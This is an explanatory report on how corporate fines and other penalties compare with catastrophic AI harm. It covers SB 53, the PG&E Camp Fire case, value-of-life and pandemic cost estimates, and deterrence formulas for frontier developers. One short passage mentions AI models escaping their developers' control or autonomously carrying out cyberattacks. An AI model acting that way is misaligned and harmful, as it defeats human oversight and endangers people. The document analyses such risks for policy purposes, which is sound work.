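# Fines and catastrophic AI harm: how corporate penalties compare with the damage, and what could replace them

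## What corporate penalties are for

Corporate penalties are the payments and orders that courts and regulators impose on companies that break rules or cause harm. In artificial intelligence, the fine can be far smaller than the damage. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, caps fines at $1 million per violation, while a pandemic that someone started with such a model's help could cost trillions of dollars.

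That gap alone does not show that the fine is too small. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a company owes the fine for failing to publish a safety plan or report an incident, for misleading the public about its risks, or for departing from its own plan. It owes the fine whether or not anybody dies, and most such lapses would not lead to disaster. The statute also leaves other legal remedies in place, so the families of the dead could still sue. Against a company with $50 billion in assets, a trillion-dollar fine would not achieve much more than a smaller one. Legislators cut the fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Whether that is too little depends on what the fine is meant to achieve and on what else the company stands to lose.

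This report covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Catastrophic harm here means mass death or injury, or damage of $1 billion or more, from one event. SB 53's threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

### Payments and orders

| Penalty | What it is | Who receives the money |
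|---|---|---|
| Fine | Money a company pays to the state for breaking a rule; many US statutes call it a civil penalty | The state |
| Compensatory damages | Money that makes good a victim's loss | The victim |
| Punitive damages | Money a court awards beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter | The victim who sued |
| Disgorgement | An order to give up the profit made from wrongdoing | In US securities cases, the wronged investors; the law is unsettled where paying them is infeasible |
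| Injunction | A court order to do something or to stop doing it | Nobody |
| Structural restriction | An order that changes what a company may own, build, run or sell | Nobody |
| Dissolution | The ending of a company's legal existence by a court or the state | Creditors, then shareholders, if anything is left |

Accident victims ordinarily receive none of the money from a fine. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of how institutions and companies responded to harm from AI, found that compensation was the only response that gave injured people direct material help. AI companies provided it in 53 cases, usually at their own discretion or after legal negotiation, and the injured had little say. When US federal judges sentence a company, however, they consult rules that put victims ahead of the treasury. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2024), a convicted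 company that owes both a fine and restitution (compensation that a criminal court orders) pays the restitution first. This matters most when the company cannot pay both in full.

Punitive damages serve a public purpose, but a private person collects the money. The Supreme Court has called them "private fines", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits on Punitive Damages Awards*.

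Disgorgement is based on the wrongdoer's gain, regardless of how much the victim lost. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the SEC, the federal securities regulator, sought more than $4.1 million from a man who had run penny-stock frauds. He objected that the SEC had not proved that any investor lost money. The justices unanimously held that it did not have to, because disgorgement takes away the offender's net profit and does not compensate anyone for a financial loss. For years the SEC had routinely sent such money to the Treasury, but the court ruled in 2020 that the money must go to victims. The court has still not decided what happens when the SEC cannot feasibly distribute the funds, as Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026) note in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*.

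A remedy that needs no proof of loss is appealing for AI because a regulator might want to take the profit from a reckless release before it harms anyone. But *Sripetch* interprets securities statutes and concerns investors whose legal rights the fraud had invaded, so an AI regulator would probably need its own statute. The profit might also be modest. The U.S. Sentencing Commission counts the money a contractor saves by skipping a required product test as gain. By that measure, a frontier developer's gain from skipping a safety test could be little more than the price of the test.

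These penalties can overlap. If a company operated mainly for a criminal purpose, the Commission's rules call for a fine large enough to take everything it owns, which effectively dissolves it.

### Four purposes

A penalty can compensate victims, deter harmful conduct, stop the offender from repeating it, or condemn it. Compensation pays people for what they lost. Deterrence influences every company that might do the same thing, before it acts, by making the unsafe choice more expensive than the safe one. Preventing a repeat concerns only the company that has already offended and may involve no payment, as when a court orders a dangerous product off the market. Condemnation is a public judgment that the company did wrong, and it can matter to a bereaved family regardless of the amount paid.

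One penalty rarely does all of this. In November 2018 the ageing electrical grid of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. KQED reported a fine of $3.48 million, the legal maximum, plus $500,000 to reimburse the cost of the investigation. The fine was about $41,000 for each death.

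The sentence had some force as condemnation. *PG&E ordered to pay $4 million for Camp fire that killed 84* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that Judge Michael Deems condemned the company's "callous disregard" for the people of the county, and said that a human defendant could have expected 90 years in prison and that the penalty did not fit the enormity of the crime. But he could not imprison a corporation, and CBS News reported that the fine would not greatly affect PG&E's finances.

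The fine compensated no one, so victims had to rely on a separate $13.5 billion settlement in PG&E's bankruptcy, which covered the fires of both 2017 and 2018 (Liedtke and Rodriguez, 2020, *PG&E to plead guilty to lethal crimes in 2018 wildfires*). That settlement fell roughly 30% short, according to FireRescue1's *Calif. governor signs bill ordering study on compensating PG&E wildfire victims* (2026). Nearly eight years after the fire, California's governor signed a law telling state regulators to study how utilities could make up the difference and to deliver recommendations by 2028 (Vasek, 2026, *Newsom signs law to help Camp Fire survivors seek full settlement awards*).

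It is harder to tell whether the fine deterred anything. Lisa Williams, who survived the fire, said, "A fine doesn't change their behavior." PG&E's shares rose more than 12% on the day it announced the plea, while the wider market fell. But this is weak evidence that the fine failed to deter, because investors may have been reacting to the governor's decision, just before, to drop his objections to the company's bankruptcy plan.

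The evidence on repeat offending is clearer. PG&E was already on federal probation for crimes related to a gas explosion that killed eight people in 2010. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022), Judge William Alsup counted at least 31 wildfires, including the Camp Fire, and 113 deaths during the five years of supervision, and wrote that the attempt to rehabilitate the company had failed. The Dixie Fire, the second largest in the state's history, began 13 months after the manslaughter sentence. A small fine cannot fully explain this, because by then PG&E had also settled claims worth $25.5 billion. Alsup blamed decades of neglected tree clearance, a backlog that would take at least seven more years to work through, and a habit of leaving the power on when it should have been switched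 off for safety.

One change in operations worked for a while. In 2019, after Alsup had urged but not ordered it, PG&E cut the power to its most exposed lines before windstorms, and none of its local distribution lines started a fire that year. Customers complained about the outages, and the company made its shutoff criteria less cautious. In 2020 a tree fell on a live line during a windstorm and started a fire that killed four people. A direct order to keep such lines switched off during windstorms might have prevented that fire even if fines didn't deter PG&E, though customers would have had more blackouts.

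### Three meanings of "proportionate"

Judges and legislators often call for a proportionate penalty without saying whether it should be proportionate to the harm, the company's fault or its ability to pay. Each of these leads to a different amount.

Proportionality measures the payment against the damage. The U.S. Supreme Court (2003) used this measure in *State Farm v. Campbell*, a suit against an insurer, when it held that $145 million in punitive damages was unconstitutionally excessive beside $1 million in compensatory damages. Sharkey (2024), in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, objects that courts "blinded by proportionality" lose sight of deterrence where a company has harmed many people. If a company injures a thousand people and only one sues, an award in proportion to that person's loss would not make the company pay for most of the harm it caused.

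A penalty is proportionate to fault if it matches how badly the company behaved. Suppose two frontier developers skip the same safety test, and a criminal uses one developer's model to kill thousands while nothing happens at the other. The two are equally at fault. A harm-based fine depends on the damage that occurred, so the second developer would pay nothing. Both would pay the same under a conduct-based fine, which is due for the dangerous act or omission whether or not damage follows.

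Setting a fine in proportion to a company's means can raise or lower it. A legislator may set a fine as a percentage of revenue so that a rich company notices it, and a judge may reduce a fine so that a poor company survives it. The case for raising fines on rich companies is weaker than it seems. If a company simply weighs costs against gains, a $10 million fine offsets a $10 million saving whether its revenue is $50 million or $50 billion. The better reasons for scaling fines to size are that large companies may do more damage, managers may ignore small sums, and the public may find a trivial fine insulting.

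The U.S. Sentencing Commission's rules combine all three. A judge generally starts with the largest of the offender's gain, the victims' loss and an amount in a table, then multiplies it according to a culpability score. Management's tolerance of crime, earlier offences, breach of a court order and obstruction of justice raise the score, while an effective compliance programme and self-reporting lower it. The judge also considers whether the company can pay. SB 53 offers much less guidance. Its fine is "dependent upon the severity of the violation", but it does not specify whether severity means damage done, carelessness, or both. Drafters of similar clauses would do well to specify which they mean.

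### Limited liability

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but, with rare exceptions such as fraud, are not responsible for the company's debts. This lets people invest in companies they do not run without risking their homes, and large ventures would struggle to raise money without it. But it also means that shareholders keep the profit if a dangerous product succeeds, while victims, insurers and taxpayers bear any damage beyond what the company is worth. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains, in its discussion of frontier developers, that such a company takes too little care because liability does not fully deter it.

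The rule protects corporate shareholders as well as human ones, so a parent company can place a risky business in a subsidiary that owns very little. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies when deciding whether a developer is large enough to be fined (the threshold is $500 million a year), but it fines only the developer. Legislators who want the parent to pay have to write that into the law.

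Some scholars have discussed making AI systems legal persons that could themselves be liable. That could make it even harder for victims to get compensation. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns of injured people "pursuing empty remedies against assetless AI defendants", although compulsory insurance could cover part of what they are owed.

### Harmful systems and criminal users

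SB 53 covers two ways a frontier developer's model can contribute to a catastrophe. The model may give a person expert-level help in making or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or it may do the damage itself, either by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder or theft if a human did it.

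When a criminal uses a developer's model to cause harm, most of the blame lies with the criminal, who has less money than the developer and is unlikely to have billions of dollars. How much the developer contributed depends on what its model added, so SB 53 doesn't count information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. Investigators may also struggle to prove that the attacker used the model.

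When an AI system acts by itself, there may be no guilty human. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that no single employee intends or foresees the harm, which results from the whole development process, perhaps through poor testing or missing safeguards. The paper points to an Australian idea called "systems intentionality", under which a court could infer a company's intent from the way it operates. If a company releases an agent with no safeguards, the court may conclude that it meant the agent to have none. Another possible approach is product liability, which holds a maker responsible for a defective design. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses this alongside proposals to make companies give up unjust profits, and notes that no established doctrine yet exists for failures of autonomous agents.

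The wording of a penalty has to cover both a model that causes harm directly and one that helps a person cause it. A fine for "causing" deaths might not apply to a developer whose model only helped a murderer. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by whether the developer's activity would "materially contribute" to the harm, which is broad enough to cover both cases.

### An invented case

A hypothetical frontier developer has yearly revenue of $20 billion and a market value of $300 billion. After a disaster, victims and the state could still collect $60 billion from it. All figures in this case are invented.

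The developer's model could enable someone to start an outbreak that kills 100,000 people and costs $700 billion in lost output. Counting each life at $13 million adds $1.3 trillion, for a total of about $2 trillion. The chance of the outbreak is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a precaution costing $500 million a year would cut it to 1 in 4,000. The authorities have an even chance of tracing a violation or an outbreak to the developer and penalising it.

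Anyone setting a penalty for this developer must first consider the harm and decide how far to trust an estimate like $2 trillion. They must then work out how large a fine would make the precaution the cheaper choice, and whether any law in force or under discussion allows a fine near that size. A company with $60 billion left to collect may be unable to pay it. In that case, the state could make the company pay before any disaster, restrict what it may do and hold its executives liable, or break it up or dissolve it. One can decide what fines should be used for only after considering those options.

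## Estimating the size of the harm

To put a figure on a catastrophe, an analyst counts the deaths and injuries, values them in dollars, and adds lost output and damaged property. Multiplying that total by the yearly chance of the catastrophe gives the expected harm. Where several catastrophes are possible, the analyst does this for each and adds up the results:

expected harm = (chance of event 1 × loss from event 1) + (chance of event 2 × loss from event 2) + …

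The loss is the damage the event would do if it happened. The expected harm is the average damage per year from that risk, which a regulator can compare with the yearly cost of a precaution.

Insurers set premiums by estimating the average loss per year, and *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) applied this method to influenza. From the yearly chance of a pandemic at each level of severity, it estimated 720,000 expected deaths and a loss of about $500 billion a year. Pandemic influenza kills nobody in most years, but the average is high because a pandemic like that of 1918, which might come once in 100 to 200 years, could kill more than 20 million people.

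### The value of a statistical life

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, attributed 73% of expected pandemic losses to deaths, so the total depends heavily on the value assigned to each death. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the total a large group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation*, each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million.

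Economists can infer the value of a statistical life from behaviour as well as from surveys. Workers demand higher pay for jobs that are more likely to kill them. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* (Viscusi, 2023) uses studies of those wage differences to estimate the value at $11.4 million for the United States. Purchases of smoke detectors and car safety features offer similar evidence.

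The US Department of Health and Human Services now values a statistical life at $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). But an agency can stop using its figure, as EPA did in January 2026 for two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*. A legislator who wants a penalty to reflect deaths would therefore be safer writing a dollar value into the statute than referring to an agency's figure.

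EPA's figure describes only small risks. EPA agrees with the many people who object that no sum is the price of a life, and states that its figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Viscusi adds that the figure overstates what people would pay to escape certain death and understates what they would demand to accept it.

The value of a statistical life is suitable for judging a precaution in advance. A dangerous AI model adds a small risk to the lives of millions of people, and the figure can help decide how much to spend on reducing that risk. It is less suitable for estimating what a developer would owe bereaved families. Courts in wrongful-death cases usually base damages on lost earnings and medical costs, and Viscusi notes that the value of a statistical life is about ten times a worker's lifetime earnings. Even if every family sued and won,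 the developer might pay only a small part of the harm as economists measure it.

The value placed on a life also varies by country, because people in richer countries will pay more to reduce a risk. Glennerster and colleagues used a worldwide average of $1.3 million, from a source that puts the US value at $7.2 million. If each country is given its own value, an outbreak in a poor country appears to do less harm than one that kills as many people in a rich country. A legislator can avoid this by using one value for everybody, but the choice of value can change the total several times over.

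For injury and illness, the health department values a year in good health at $726,000 and counts a year in poor health as a loss of some fraction of that amount.

### What COVID-19 cost

The Harvard economists Cutler and Summers (2020) made the most familiar estimate of a whole pandemic's cost. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, they forecast that COVID-19 would cost the United States more than $16 trillion, or about 90% of a year's national output, assuming that the country largely contained the virus by the autumn of 2021.

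Cutler and Summers explain their calculation in *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”*. They measured lost output as the gap between the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts for 2020 to 2030 made before and after the virus arrived. For deaths, they assumed that 5,000 people a week would continue to die for another year, added 40% for extra deaths from other causes, and valued the resulting 625,000 deaths at a deliberately low $7 million each. They expected a third of the 3.2 million survivors of severe disease to lose 35% of their quality of life. Finally, they counted 79 million more adults with anxiety or depression for one year, at $20,000 each.

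Eighteen months later, the think tank Institute for Progress redid the calculation with newer data in *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022). The total was again about $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion, but it was made up of different parts.

| Loss to the United States | Cutler and Summers | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 trillion | $1.3 to $2.4 trillion |
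| Deaths | $4.4 trillion | $3.3 to $6.5 trillion |
| Long-term illness | $2.6 trillion | $0.8 to $2.9 trillion |
| Mental illness | $1.6 trillion | $2.3 to $6.3 trillion |
| Lost schooling | No estimate | $0.8 to $1.7 trillion |
| Cost of relief spending | No estimate | $1.0 to $1.9 trillion |

The totals agree partly by luck. The economy recovered much faster than the 2020 forecast assumed, cutting the lost output by more than two-thirds. Far more people died than Cutler and Summers expected, but the institute valued the years of life lost, and many victims were old. Mental illness affected more people and lasted two years instead of one.

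Even after the event, economists disagree about each part. The USC Schaeffer Center's *COVID-19’s Total Cost to the U.S. Economy Will Reach $14 Trillion* (2023) put lost output alone at $14 trillion over four years, at least five times the institute's figure. Estimates of lost output depend on how well the economy would have done without the virus, which nobody can observe. Viscusi valued 1.1 million deaths at $12.7 trillion, while *Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America* (Silva, Goosby and Reid, 2023) put the loss from one million at $3.57 trillion.

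Small technical choices can matter as much. Cutler and Summers valued a year in good health at $100,000 when they estimated the cost of mental illness. Using the health department's current value of $726,000 would raise that estimate from $1.6 trillion to about $11 trillion.

A pandemic destroys hardly any property, so a penalty scaled to property damage would miss nearly all of the harm. A rule that bases a penalty on "damage" therefore has to specify which losses count.

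### What a large cyberattack could cost

Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model an attack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. They estimated how much output 107 countries would lose over five years at three levels of severity. The loss was $2.2 trillion at the mildest level and $16 trillion at the most severe, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion, more than any other country. The model measures only lost output, so it leaves out any deaths.

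Lloyd's put the probability of the mildest version at 3.32%, the middle one at 0.5% and the worst at 0.12%, which makes the expected loss about $140 billion. It described these as probabilities over the next five years, but it also called the mildest version a 1-in-30-year event, which would mean a 3.3% chance every year. The expected loss is about $28 billion a year if the probabilities cover five years, or $140 billion a year if they are annual. Anyone using the figure to set a penalty would need to find out which is right.

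The scenario covers cyberattacks in general and does not isolate what AI adds. In *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* (2026), CyberCube, which sells cyber-risk analysis to insurers, called for cyber catastrophe modelers to begin including AI.

### The invented case

The $2 trillion loss in the invented case consists of $700 billion in lost output and 100,000 deaths valued at $13 million each, a little below the agencies' current figures. At a chance of 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected harm is $2 billion a year. The precaution cuts the chance to 1 in 4,000 and the expected harm to $0.5 billion. It prevents $1.5 billion of expected harm a year and costs $500 million, so it is well worth taking.

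The table changes one assumption at a time. The values per life come from the agencies and studies above, and every other figure is invented.

| Assumption | Total loss | Expected harm per year | With the precaution | Harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $2 trillion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $6.6 million a life | $1.36 trillion | $1.36 billion | $0.34 billion | $1.02 billion |
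| $21.5 million a life | $2.85 trillion | $2.85 billion | $0.71 billion | $2.14 billion |
| $1.3 million a life | $0.83 trillion | $0.83 billion | $0.21 billion | $0.62 billion |
| Both chances ten times lower | $2 trillion | $0.2 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.15 billion |

The precaution is worth its $500 million at every value per life in the table. It stops being worthwhile only if the total loss falls below about $670 billion, a third of the original estimate. But if both probabilities are ten times lower, it costs more than three times what it saves. A regulator in this position can use a rough value per life and should spend most of its effort on estimating the probabilities.

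### Why the estimates are unreliable

The probability is the hardest part to estimate. Natural pandemics at least have a historical record. Glennerster and colleagues built on a study that documented 476 epidemics since 1600. They used all four centuries to estimate how common large epidemics are compared with small ones, and the last 20 years to estimate how often epidemics of any size now occur. Together, these gave a chance of about 1% a year for a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19.

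Nobody can estimate the harm from a pandemic started deliberately with the help of AI by looking at past cases, because there are none. Even without AI, biological attacks are very rare, making up 0.02% of terrorist attacks in history, according to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Researchers instead ask experts to estimate the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, before considering further advances in AI. Such a forecast is better than nothing, but checking a probability this low against events will take a long time.

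Estimates of average harm also depend heavily on the worst outcomes. The severity of epidemics has a fat tail, meaning that enormous events are rare but not rare enough to ignore when calculating the average. Glennerster and colleagues calculated expected losses of $712 billion a year on the assumption that no pandemic could be deadlier than the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza. When they removed that cap and allowed for pandemics as severe as human extinction, the figure more than doubled to $1.5 trillion. Both calculations used the same historical data, and the increase came entirely from pandemics worse than any in that data.

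Suppose the model in the invented case also creates a 1-in-a-million chance each year of an outbreak that kills a billion people. At $13 million a life, the deaths would amount to $13,000 trillion in harm, so the expected harm would rise by $13 billion a year, more than six times the original $2 billion. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, which no expert can reliably distinguish from 1 in a million, the increase would be $1.3 billion.

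The $13,000 trillion is roughly a hundred times what the world produces in a year, so it is not a meaningful sum either. The value of a statistical life is based on small payments for small risks, and Viscusi notes that it falls when the change in risk is very large, because people run out of money to spend on safety. An estimate should therefore state the largest event it includes and report anything larger separately, so that one guess about the most extreme events does not determine the total.

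The method fails completely for extinction. There would be no victims left to compensate and no court to order payment. An estimate based on what living people would pay to reduce their own risk also leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. Legislators can still decide that the risk justifies strict precautions, but they cannot use a calculation of damages to determine how strict those precautions should be.

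### The developer's share

When a criminal uses a model to start an outbreak, part of the risk may have existed without the model. One way to measure the developer's share is to compare the chance of the outbreak with and without it:

developer's share = (chance with the model − chance without it) ÷ chance with the model

The specialists in the forecasting study thought the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. By this formula, AI would account for 80% of the higher risk. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which combines historical cases with expert judgment, gives a similar estimate for attacks by individuals. If AI enabled many more science graduates to make a dangerous virus and plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from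 0.15% to 1%. That increase would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. Both forecasts cover AI as a whole, so a single developer's share would be smaller.

In the invented case, the model adds all of the 1-in-1,000 risk. If a quarter of that risk would have existed anyway, the developer's share would be three-quarters of the $2 billion in yearly expected harm, or $1.5 billion.

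*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helps beginners with computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Across eight sets of tasks, beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models working alone often did better than the beginners who used them, so people who learn to use them well may get more help than the experiment measured.

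Someone who is four times as accurate on a test is not four times as likely to succeed in an attack, because a plan with several steps fails if the person cannot manage one of them, and some steps require practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) makes this point about computer-based tests and describes a randomised trial in which beginners attempted five tasks in a real laboratory. Such trials are better evidence of what a criminal could achieve, but their results go out of date quickly, so a court should want evidence about the model the attacker used rather than an older one.

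In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI signed a letter to Congress warning of "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The letter doesn't show how much any model adds to the risk, but a company whose chief executive signed it would struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen an AI-assisted biological attack.

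The formula can understate each developer's share of the harm when several sell similar models. If the attacker could have got the same help from a competitor, removing one model would hardly change the chance of the outbreak. Each developer could then claim a share close to zero, even though together they had greatly raised the risk. A statute can prevent this by comparing each model with what people could do without any AI, as the experiment with beginners who had only the internet did.

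The criminal is responsible for all of the harm by the same formula, because there would have been no attack without the criminal. The developer may also be responsible for 75% of it. A court awarding compensation has to divide the damages between them so that victims do not collect $3.5 trillion for a $2 trillion loss. But the shares don't need to add up to 100% for deterrence, because the developer's precaution prevents the same $1.5 billion of expected harm a year however much blame the criminal deserves.

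## Calculating a fine that would deter

A company that weighs costs against gains compares the price of a precaution with the fine it expects to pay for doing without. The expected fine is the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If offenders escape half the time, a $10 million fine costs them only $5 million on average, and the state has to double it to get the full effect. The general rule is:

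fine = harm ÷ chance of having to pay

*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) illustrates the rule with an act that causes $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of being detected. The fine should be $4,000. An offender then pays $1,000 on average, equal to the harm, and has no reason to commit the act unless it is worth more than that to them. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham noted essentially the same formula in 1789.

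The modern theory began with *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). Becker looked for the mix of policing and punishment that minimises society's total loss from the harm of offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. If catching offenders cost nothing, the state could catch them all, and the best fine would equal the harm done by one more offence. Because it costs money, the state can save by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection costs an offender the same on average as a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance, and it requires fewer inspectors. But this works only while offenders can pay the larger fine. Becker concluded that the state cannot rely on fines alone when the harm exceeds what the offender owns.

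The same reasoning gives a formula for punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award them only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If compensatory damages already cover the harm, punitive damages supply the rest:

punitive damages = harm × (1 − chance of having to pay) ÷ chance of having to pay

In the invented case, the outbreak does $2 trillion of harm and the developer has a 50% chance of having to pay for it, so under the rule the developer should pay $4 trillion if it is held liable. Compensatory damages count towards this total, so $2 trillion to the victims and a $2 trillion fine would be enough. The developer's expected payment would then equal the expected harm, so the precaution would save the developer three times what it costs.

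But a $4 trillion fine is about 67 times the $60 billion that anyone could collect. A smaller fine would persuade the developer to take this one precaution, but it would still have to be at least $1.33 trillion. Perfect detection would only halve both fines.

### Fining the omission

The state can penalize risky conduct before it causes harm. Polinsky and Shavell compare harm-based and conduct-based penalties using a chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The owner could face an expected penalty of $10 million after a rupture, or $1 million for using the tank at all. The second penalty is lower because it is due whether or not the tank ruptures, and both give the owner the same reason to replace the tank. But an owner with $2 million can pay only the second.

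The gap is far wider for a risk of 1 in 1,000. If the developer in the invented case omits the precaution, it saves $500 million a year and has an even chance of a fine. To make the omission unprofitable, the fine must exceed:

cost of the precaution ÷ chance of having to pay = $500 million ÷ ½ = $1 billion for each year of omission

A regulator could instead make the expected fine equal to the harm that the omission adds. The precaution prevents $1.5 billion of expected harm a year, so the fine would be:

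added expected harm ÷ chance of having to pay = $1.5 billion ÷ ½ = $3 billion for each year of omission

Either fine would deter this developer, but the regulator needs different information to set each one. The $1 billion fine works only if the regulator has the precaution's cost right. If the precaution costs $800 million, omitting it saves more than the $500 million the developer expects to pay. The $3 billion fine works for any cost up to $1.5 billion, above which the precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents. But setting it requires an estimate of the yearly risk, which is much harder to establish than the cost of a safety test or an extra team of engineers. A legislator could use the cost of the precaution to set a minimum fine and the added harm to set a maximum.

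Even $3 billion is only a twentieth of what the state could collect from the developer. A fine can therefore deter conduct that risks a catastrophe even if it is far too small to pay for the damage.

The fine has to grow with the length of the violation. A developer that skips the precaution for ten years saves $5 billion, so a single $1 billion fine would leave it $4 billion better off even if it were certain to be caught.

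All these amounts are sensitive to the chance of having to pay, as the table shows. The table's figures all come from the invented case.

| Chance of having to pay | Harm-based fine after the outbreak | Smallest conduct-based fine that deters, per year | Conduct-based fine equal to the added harm, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.2 trillion | $0.56 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 50% | $4 trillion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
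| 25% | $8 trillion | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| 5% | $40 trillion | $10 billion | $30 billion |

If there are so few inspectors that an omission has only a 5% chance of leading to a fine, even the conduct-based fine starts to strain the developer's resources. Hiring more inspectors may then be cheaper than relying on a fine the company could barely pay, and it may also deter more. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of conviction affects crime more than the severity of the sentence. In his theory, this would mean that offenders like taking risks. If the managers of an ambitious AI company do too, halving the chance of detection and doubling the fine would weaken deterrence.

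### A named precaution and an inspector

A conduct-based fine needs a rule that names the precaution. If the law required only "reasonable care", the developer and the regulator could argue for years about whether that included a particular safeguard. If the rule instead required a certain test before release, or a filter on requests for help with dangerous pathogens, both sides could check whether the developer had complied. Because such safeguards go out of date, the legislature would probably have to let a regulator revise the requirements.

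The regulator also needs inspectors who can detect a missing precaution. A filter on a model's answers is software on the developer's computers, and the developer could switch it off between visits. Inspectors would need the right to test the running system and to read records that the company cannot secretly alter. Air pollution law offers a precedent. *Profiting from Pollution* (Atkinson, 2023) explains that the EPA can enter a plant, sample its emissions and make the operator install monitoring equipment.

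A regulator weakens deterrence when it misses violations, and also when it fines companies that complied, because companies gain less from complying if they may be fined anyway. Polinsky and Shavell show that deterrence depends on the difference between a violator's chance of being fined and a compliant company's. Suppose that the regulator in the invented case would wrongly fine a compliant developer one year in ten. The difference falls from 50 percentage points to 40, and the smallest fine that deters rises from $1 billion to $1.25 billion.

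Even with better inspection, a developer that takes the precaution pays nothing for the $0.5 billion of expected harm that remains each year. Polinsky and Shavell point out that such companies do too much of the dangerous activity, because the price of their product leaves out the remaining harm. A developer could follow every rule and still release twice as many risky models. A conduct-based fine also cannot penalize a developer for lacking a safeguard that nobody has thought to require. Strict liability, meaning liability for harm even where the company took reasonable care, gives the developer a reason to consider both how many risky models it releases and what further safeguards it could add, although only up to the amount it could pay. Legislators who adopt conduct-based fines therefore have good reason to keep liability for the harm as well.

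### Evidence from other industries

The calculation assumes that companies respond to expected fines. The chemical company DuPont, which emitted the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades, seems to have behaved as the theory predicts. Shapira and Zingales (2017), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, concluded from documents that polluting was rational for the company, even if preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health. According to Atkinson, their figures imply that polluting was the profitable choice as long as DuPont thought its chance of detection was below 19%. DuPont eventually lost money on the pollution only because it was caught.

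Other polluters profited even after they were caught. Atkinson examined federal civil cases under the Clean Air Act against power plants, refineries and other fixed sources. He used EPA's method to estimate what each company had gained by delaying the cost of compliance, then subtracted the penalty. The company still profited in 36% of cases, and almost every large violation was profitable. The penalties totalled $961 million, against $31.7 billion in compliance costs. The true gains were probably larger, because the available dates understate how long the violations lasted.

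One of these companies, ASARCO, ran a copper smelter in Arizona that needed $150 million of work to meet an emissions standard. Atkinson estimates that delaying this work was worth about $32.6 million to the company, while the penalty and accompanying community projects cost $13.5 million. The statute would have allowed a penalty of about $139 million.

In every case where the company profited, EPA had the authority to impose a larger penalty and its own policy called for one, so raising the maximum would not have helped. A drafter who wants a fine to deter should also set a minimum, higher than the one in EPA's policy, which is meant at least to remove the company's gain. Removing the gain is enough only if every violator pays. In the invented case, a $500 million fine would take back everything the developer saved, but with an even chance of escaping the fine, its expected cost would be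 only $250 million.

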